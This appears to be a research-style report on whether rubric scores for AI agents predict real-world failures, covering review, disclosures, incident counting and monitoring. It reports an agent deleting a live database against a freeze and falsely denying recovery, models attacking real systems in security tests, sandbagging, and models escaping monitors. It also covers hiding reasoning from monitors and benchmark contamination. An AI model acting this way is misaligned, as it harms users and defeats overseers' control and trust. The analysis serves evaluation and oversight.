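If a user doesn't interrupt a turn, they may have watched it and found nothing wrong, missed an error, or left the room. The log looks the same in all three cases. Approval rates are also ambiguous. The newsletter Resilient Cyber puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%. Users could reach that rate by approving carelessly, or by reviewing perfectly if 93% of the requests were sound. To distinguish these cases, a researcher needs to know which requests deserved approval.

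Anthropic also can't see whether a customer's staff check an agent's work later, and it can't always tell a real action from a simulated one. For example, it doesn't know whether the financial trades in its data took place.

Logs could help show how well people review after hours of prompts, which the short experiments left open. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions. But measuring any decline in their attention would require known errors at different points in the week, which ordinary logs don't contain.

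### What developers disclose

A buyer who can't see a supplier's logs may have to score an agent from public documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how little these documents contain. It covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 and records 45 facts about each, including eight about safety. The researchers used public information and developers' corrections, and didn't test the agents' behaviour.

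| Subject | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Developer discloses no internal safety results | 25 |
| No information found on outside testing | 23 |
| Documents a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| Has a safety report on the agent itself, not just the underlying model | 4 |

Of the 240 safety entries, 135 were empty. Enterprise agents had the highest share of empty entries, at 66%, and chat agents the lowest, at 44%. A retailer's refund agent would probably run on an enterprise platform, where some safeguards also depend on the retailer's setup.

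Staufer and colleagues write "none found" when they found no public information about a feature and "none" when they confirmed that it was absent. Suppose a buyer scores an agent on eight safety criteria and finds evidence on only three, of which the agent meets two. The agent scores 25% if missing evidence counts as failure, as it does in the CASE study of deployments, and 67% if the buyer leaves out the unknown criteria. Neither score is much use without a note that five criteria are unknown.

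Leaving criteria without public evidence out of a score rewards suppliers that publish only good results, while counting those criteria as failures penalises suppliers that test thoroughly but keep the results private. The buyer can report the known results separately from the share of criteria that have evidence, then ask the supplier for the missing evidence. Even if the supplier provides all of it, a documented stop button may not work. For some enterprise platforms, the only documented options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

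### Errors when review can't keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, but review changed a great deal over the same period.

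| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. For every 100 pull requests before, 11 of which had no human review, there are now 310, of which about 99 have none. The number that no other person has reviewed is therefore about nine times as high.

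Reverts count only the errors that someone notices and chooses to undo, so less review could let more errors through without raising the count. Complaints about the refund agent have a similar gap, because customers complain about refunds that are too small but many don't report ones that are too large. He, Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether developers were more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, and found no clear difference. They caution that both measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain.

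Automated review expanded while the revert rate stayed stable, and it may have caught errors that people would otherwise have found. The stable rate is therefore weak evidence either that human review was working or that the company could do without it.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By Lemkin's account, posted online at the time, he had told the agent to change nothing without permission. It still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also told him he couldn't restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

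Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. The company then began automatically separating development databases from live ones and announced a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and no software enforced it. Scoring the agent on a control criterion could have revealed this weakness in advance. CAGE-1, for example, gives its higher levels only to controls that software enforces at the moment of action. Replit would rightly have earned credit on a criterion that covered only whether users can restore data. To catch the agent's false statement about recovery, a tester would have had to compare it with what the system could do.

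### Claude models in outside systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases where Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each exercise, a model had to find a piece of hidden information on a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the people running the tests had misconfigured them and left the connection open. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products, which is normal for such tests.

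The models behaved differently once they were online:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional one.
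- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the systems were real. In most reruns from points in the same record, it carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covered only the first three cases. At the time, the company considered them closer to operational failures. After further experiments, it concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task.

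### Configuration or agent

This table separates what the people in charge had set up from what the agent did.

| Dimension | Replit: set-up | Replit: agent | Claude tests: set-up | Claude tests: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Could delete live data | Deleted it without approval | Open internet connection, runs of 10 to 34 hours | Acted against systems outside the exercise |
| Control | No software enforced the freeze | Ignored the freeze | No stated limits on targets, safeguards off | Mostly carried on despite signs that the systems were real |
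| Error recovery | Restore function worked | Said that it wouldn't work | One model couldn't abort its task | One model stopped by itself |
| Trust | No known check on the agent's statements | Gave false information about recovery | One type of monitor relied on the model's reasoning | Reasoned in a biased way |

The set-up criteria would have been the easiest to test. Someone could have tried to reach an outside address before each cybersecurity exercise, or to delete a dummy record from Replit's live database during a freeze. Each check would probably have prevented the harm in its own case without any change to the model. A supplier's score can't cover these criteria, because each customer may configure the agent differently.

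The agents' behaviour still matters, because set-ups fail and some tasks need real access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after its testers had deliberately connected it. Better isolation alone wouldn't prevent such failures when an agent needs the internet to do its job.

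A rubric based on Anthropic's existing tests would probably have missed the behaviour, because the company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It has since built one, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those rates may not apply to real systems, because the exercise is simulated.

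Monitoring needs its own criterion. Anthropic didn't find one January 2026 case until August. When the company tested new monitors on the records, those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A rater should check how quickly monitors detect a planted violation, and whether they still detect it when the agent gives an innocent explanation.

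These two incidents look easier to foresee in hindsight than they were. Many agents probably lack the same safeguards but have never caused an incident, so two cases can't show how much a low score raises the risk of one.

### What counts as a control incident

In the October 2026 guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA, a control incident involves significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits, including implicit limits. It can happen in development, testing or use, and it need not harm anyone outside the organisation.

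A near-miss is an event that stops short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the refund agent tried to raise its own payment limit and the payment system blocked the change, the retailer would presumably record a near-miss. Near-miss records can reveal weak controls before anyone loses money.

The Replit deletion fits the definition of a control incident if the customer counts as the operator, since Lemkin set the freeze and Replit ran the service. The Claude cases are harder to classify because the models had instructions to attack something but no explicit list of permitted targets. They still seem to qualify, because an exercise with a fictional target implies that real companies are off limits. They were also cybersecurity incidents for the companies affected. Under the guidance, an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer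 system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

Other definitions would produce different counts. In an earlier presentation, NIST proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from their misuse or malfunction. A blocked attempt to raise the refund limit causes no harm, so it might not appear in either category.

The guidance also calls on organisations to set severity scores, notify affected parties and the government, and share information publicly. These steps are voluntary, and the agencies have deferred further work on severity scores, so a supplier that reports every near-miss could look worse than one that reports only serious losses.

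### Why incident counts give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail. If one supplier reports 4 wrong payments in 2 million and another reports 1 in 10,000, the first has more incidents but a lower failure rate (2 per million, compared with 100 per million). Public incident reports rarely include the number of actions. Anthropic's usage data include the number of actions but not the number of errors.

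Even a company with full records may struggle to choose the right denominator for a failure rate. Anthropic found the first three Claude cases in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, or one case per 47,000. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found four cases, or one per 120 million. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so neither figure is a failure rate. The right denominator is the number of runs in which the connection was open by mistake. The numerator is also uncertain, because the four incidents took place over seven runs.

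The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly people search. The first scan missed the fourth case because it left out transcripts of some runs that also had internet access. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that many researchers at AI companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer. Anthropic's wide search of its own records found no other cases as serious, but it can't rule them out at other companies.

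The retailer can estimate the agent's error rate by checking a random sample of its refunds. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 refunds in a month and customers report 12 errors. If a clerk checks 500 random refunds and finds 10 wrong, that suggests an error rate of about 2%, or around 200 errors that month. The true number could plausibly be from about 110 to 360, and even 110 is about nine times the number customers reported.

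## Whether scores predict failures in use

To check whether a rubric's scores predict failures in use, someone would have to score a group of agents, deploy them and compare their failure rates with their scores.

### What a test of prediction needs

Such a test has four requirements:

- Raters finish scoring before the agents start work, and nobody changes the scores or weights once failures appear.
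- The test covers many agents. With only two, the higher-scoring one would have the lower failure rate half the time by luck.
- Somebody counts the agents' actions as well as their failures, to give a failure rate for each agent.
- The people who record failures don't know the scores. An auditor who knows that an agent scored 92 may check its refunds less carefully and find fewer errors.

The rubric should also predict failures better than a simpler measure does. In the Princeton tests, the most accurate agents were also the most reliable overall, so a rubric might predict failures only because its scores rise with accuracy. In that case, the retailer could save money by running 100 test refunds and counting the correct ones.

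Car safety ratings have passed a similar test. In 2011, Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared the institute's side-impact crash-test ratings with records of real crashes. They estimated that when a vehicle was struck on the driver's side, the driver was 70% less likely to die if the vehicle was rated good than if it was rated poor.

Several conditions that made this comparison possible for cars don't hold for agents. A car stays mechanically much the same for years, but a supplier can change an agent overnight. People kept driving cars with poor ratings, so deaths in those cars appeared in the records, whereas a company may never deploy an agent that scores badly. Official records cover fatal crashes whatever the car's rating, but no comparable register exists for agents' mistakes. An agent might also recognise that it is being tested and behave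 differently, which a car can't do.

### The closest study of an agent

No well-known study of agents seems to meet all four requirements. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of more than 40 experts and lists predictive validity in real deployments among the subjects that still need research.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, come close in some respects to testing whether scores predict failures in use. They studied Zara, an agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches. The rubric had nine parts, including interruptions, delays, coherence, sound quality and whether the interview reached a proper outcome. Each part's score was the share of its items that the agent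 passed, and the overall index was the average of the nine scores.

After adjusting for differences between reviewers, the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. The share of interviews with critical failures peaked at 6.3% and then fell to 2.5%. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. At that rate, the relative fall over four months would be about a third.

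The adjustment mattered because one reviewer was 0.79 standard deviations harsher than another on the same batches. The harsher reviewer joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on. That alone would lower the average score by about 0.4 standard deviations and hide most of the improvement.

The support tickets are useful evidence because they came from outside the scoring process. But the study followed only one agent, so it can't show whether agents with higher scores fail less often. The index and the tickets improved over the same months, so anything else that changed then could have affected both. Zhang and Esposito claim only that the two measures moved in the same direction, since users may have become more or less willing to complain.

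The rubric mainly measures call quality, and audio and video falling out of sync accounted for 73% of the critical failures. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether scores for control or autonomy predict failures in use.

### Whether test results carry over

Comparing scores on two tests is easier than finding out whether a score predicts failures in use. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a competition in which agents from 149 teams handled industrial maintenance tasks. The organisers ranked the teams on public tasks and again in a hidden evaluation. A rank correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

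The correlation was 0.69 for planning, across 20 teams, though average scores were 11.3 points lower in the hidden evaluation. It was −0.13 for carrying out the tasks, across 13 teams, but that estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.64 to 0.45). A test of prediction needs many agents to avoid such imprecision.

Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents by how well each agent's position holds up on new tasks, but they consider the evidence too limited to confirm their argument. An agent could also keep its position in a hidden evaluation and still fail in use, because both rankings come from tests.

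A score can also rise without the agent becoming more useful. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 problems from open-source projects. An agent solves a problem if its code change passes automated tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons the company stopped reporting results on it.

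One reason was faulty grading. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many tests required details that were missing from the task description. One imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

The 138 problems were unusually hard, so the flaw rate doesn't apply to the other 362. Even so, the flawed problems, about 82 of them, make up 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

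The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of particular problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. A higher score could therefore mean that a model remembered more answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least about 10 points of that 80.3% must come from broken ones. Some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the tasks.

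A project's maintainers could reasonably reject such a fix even though it passed every test. The refund agent could pass a test that checks the amount of the refund but not whether the customer received it. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), tests that check only outcomes can also miss harmful steps, such as bypassing a security policy or acting without the user's confirmation.

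*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes agent evaluation as three layers whose faults compound if they are independent. If each layer were 90% valid, the whole evaluation would be at most 73% valid (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### A forecast that did fairly well

OpenAI has had more success predicting specific kinds of misbehaviour. Its researchers take past conversations, have a new model write the replies, and count how often each problem appears. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they tested this method on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they made their final predictions before looking at data from real use.

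*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the GPT-5.4 study predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. In a comparison of types with changes this large, the simulation was also a more accurate predictor than the previous model's real rate in 8 of 11 cases.

This comes closer to testing prediction than the benchmark studies do, because the researchers fixed their forecasts in advance and compared them with real use. But they forecast how often particular problems would occur in one company's models, and did not test whether a rubric's scores predict failures across many agents. OpenAI has also applied the method to agents that use tools.

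The retailer could do something similar by replaying last month's refund requests to a new agent in a copy of the payment system. It could then compare the predicted rate of wrong payments with the rate in a sample of real refunds. That prediction would probably be more useful than a general trust score, though the copy would have to respond as the bank does.

### Rare failures need large samples

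If an agent fails at a rate p and its runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that a tester can't rule out with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so 300 clean runs leave a limit of about 1%, as with the stop test.

The table applies this limit to an agent that makes 200 refunds a day for 250 days a year.

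| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Wrong refunds a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 4,750 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

Comparing groups of agents also takes a lot of data. Suppose high-scoring agents make 1 wrong payment per 10,000 refunds and low-scoring agents make 2. After 100,000 refunds in each group, a researcher would expect about 10 wrong payments from the high-scoring group and 20 from the low-scoring group. Even if the groups were equally reliable, chance would split 30 wrong payments at least that unevenly about one time in ten.

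Testers can use fewer runs by creating the conditions in which failures are likely. Engineers call this accelerated testing, and Pan and colleagues include it among the established methods that can work for AI. Suppose the bank's confirmation gets lost for 1 refund in 2,000, and the agent pays twice in 20% of those cases. That makes 1 double payment in 10,000 refunds. A tester would expect about 3 double payments in 30,000 ordinary runs, but about 20 in 100 runs with a lost confirmation.

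To turn that result into a failure rate, the tester needs to know how often confirmations get lost in use. The method also finds only the kinds of failure that someone thought to test for.

### Low-scoring agents never go into use

If a retailer rejects every agent that scores below 70, it never learns how often those agents would have failed, so it cannot test whether 70 is a good threshold. It can compare agents that scored 75 with agents that scored 90, but that narrower range makes any link between scores and failures harder to see.

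El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that companies use evaluation results to decide whether to approve agents, widen their tasks, grant them autonomy or withdraw them from use. Companies may therefore supervise a low-scoring agent more closely, which can make its record look better than a high-scoring agent's.

Suppose an agent that scored 72 gets 5 refunds in 100 wrong, but a clerk checks its work and catches 70% of the errors, so only 1.5 wrong refunds per 100 reach customers. Another agent scored 90 and gets 2 in 100 wrong, but nobody checks its work, so both reach customers. A researcher who counted customer complaints could conclude that higher scores lead to more failures.

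The retailer can avoid this by counting errors before the clerk corrects them, and by recording each agent's permissions and supervision. It can also run rejected agents in the background, where they propose refunds for real requests but can't pay them, to see whether they make more wrong decisions. This wouldn't show how they respond when a real payment fails, which would need a separate test in a copy of the payment system.

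### Models may recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test or perform below its ability. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. A low score for a dangerous ability may therefore understate that ability, though the finding doesn't show that the model underperforms unprompted.

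A model could recognise a refund test from round numbers, obviously invented names or a rule violation in every second request. Replaying real requests makes the test harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models judged simulated conversations to be tests about as often as real ones, which was not true of traditional evaluations.

Testers can also compare how the agent behaves in runs where its reasoning mentions a test and in runs where it doesn't. This comparison is less useful if the agent suspects a test but doesn't write that down. Random checks of real refunds are a better safeguard, because they measure what the agent did in use, whether or not it believed it was being tested.

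In the Claude incidents, models mistook real systems for part of an exercise, so a tester should also check whether the agent stays within its limits when it believes nothing is real.

### A score describes one configuration

A score applies only to the configuration tested, and it can go out of date even if the company doesn't change that configuration. In the study of Zara, micro1 made only three updates to the working version that affected its behaviour, but its reliability also changed considerably between those updates. A model supplier can change a model without renaming it, and the kinds of people who use the agent can change too.

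Zhang and Esposito estimate how long an evaluation stays useful with the formula

s = (D² − P₀) / q

where s is the number of weeks, D is the size of change that matters to the company, P₀ is the uncertainty just after an evaluation, and q is how much uncertainty each further week adds. For example, if D is 0.5, P₀ is 0.05 and q is 0.04, the evaluation stays useful for five weeks. If q doubles, it lasts only two and a half.

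For Zara, they also estimated about five weeks, using the largest change they had seen after an update as D. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes, and other agents may change faster or slower.

Rare failures are even harder to study when scores go out of date quickly. The refund agent makes about 5,000 refunds in the five working weeks before its score goes out of date. If 1 payment in 10,000 were wrong, the retailer would most likely see none in that time. Several companies could combine their records if they used the same version of the agent with the same permissions. The retailer could also study more common events, such as corrections by clerks or blocked attempts to exceed a limit, but it would first have to show that these are linked to serious failures.

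In either case, each score needs a date and a full description of the configuration, and each failure should count against the version running at the time. Cheaper tests make it practical to keep scores current. Under Zhang and Esposito's simplified model, cutting the cost of an evaluation to a quarter justifies running it about twice as often.

### Criteria that rely on readable reasoning

Some criteria credit an agent for writing out its reasoning, because a reviewer or another model can then check why it acted. That credit may mean less for newer models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)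 presents the same findings for a wider audience.

Models can now solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra did this with maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and roughly estimated the limit at 15 to 40 minutes. Deciding on one refund probably takes much less thought, so an agent might not need to write down any of its reasoning.

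Models have also become better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggle to do so over very long passages. AISI's tests don't show how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but says its reasoning is still legible and informative, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

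Monitoring actions instead of reasoning only partly solves the problem. In another AISI test, models tried to escape from a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them. The test used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

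If a rubric gives full marks for readable reasoning, an agent could keep the same score after a model upgrade even though its reasoning reveals less. A better test is to plant violations and see whether the monitors catch them, especially if the tester tries giving the monitors the reasoning alone, the actions alone and both, and repeats the test after each upgrade. For the refund agent, the most dependable check may be the payment record, because it shows where the money went regardless of what the agent wrote.

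### Whether a rubric has to predict

A rubric can be useful without predicting failures if it exposes missing controls. For example, scoring an agent might show that nobody on a retailer's night shift has permission to stop it if it starts paying strangers. The retailer can fix that the same day, without a study of 40 agents to show that the control is needed. The unenforced freeze at Replit was a similar gap.

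Qi and colleagues tested an agent in 24 scenarios, designed fixes for the failures they found, and tested it again. Its violation rate fell from 16.7% to 4.2%, with no new refusals of legitimate requests. If each scenario ran once, that is a drop from four violations to one, so this result is based on very few cases. The same fixes improved all 13 systems in a set of 100 scenarios, which suggests that they weren't specific to one agent, though the gains were measured in tests and not in daily use.

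Scores can also serve as records. El Filali and Bedar argue that companies should be able to audit their evaluation results and thresholds so they can later explain why they approved an agent. A dated record that an agent failed the stop test would help an investigator even if the total score did not predict failures in use.

But finding a problem helps only if someone can act on it. In Zhang and Esposito's model, an evaluation has no value for reliability if the company can't change its repairs in response. A retailer with no influence over its supplier and no engineers of its own might gain little from a list of 15 weaknesses, unless it is willing to narrow the agent's permissions or stop using it.

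This defence works better for individual criteria than for a total score. A tester can check in an afternoon whether the stop button works, and the reason for having one is clear. Approving agents at 70 and rejecting them at 69, or certifying an agent as reliable, makes sense only if the total is related to later failures, and a list of missing controls isn't evidence that it is. Tabassi and colleagues warn that the evidence for certifying agents will remain in doubt if test performance doesn't reliably predict how they behave in use.
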